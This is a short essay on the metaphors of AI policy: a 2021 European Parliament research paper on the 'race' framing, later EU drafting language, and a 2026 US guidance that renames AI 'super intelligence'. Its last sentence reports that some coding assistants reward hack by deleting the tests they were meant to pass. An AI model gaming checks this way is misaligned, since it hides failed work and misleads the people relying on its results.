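On 8 June 2021, about seven weeks after the Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Parliament's research service published *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?*, a paper on the metaphors in AI policy. It observes that even the name "artificial intelligence" relies on a metaphor that compares the technology to a human quality, and that people regularly describe its development as a race. Such images can be so powerful that it becomes difficult to discuss AI in any other terms. The paper argues that they emphasise competition over cooperation, and asks whether new metaphors could help people set more ambitious goals and different criteria for success.

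That last question bears on reward hacking. The only measure of success in a race is who finishes first, so governments that adopt that measure have chosen a proxy for what they want from the technology.

There is no sign that the paper changed the legislation. The Act kept the term "artificial intelligence", which was almost unavoidable. When the chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter presented it in 2025, they wrote about what Europe must do if it "wants to lead" in both innovation and regulation. But they also asked the AI Office to work much more closely with other jurisdictions.

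American officials have since gone in the opposite direction. Their October 2026 guidance replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout, including in the name of the centre that helped to write it. Yet its definition of a "super intelligence agent" requires only that a system can take in information and act by itself towards a given goal. Such a system is typically a generative model with software that gives it tools. The definition would therefore cover ordinary coding assistants, including those that reward hack by deleting the tests they were meant to pass.
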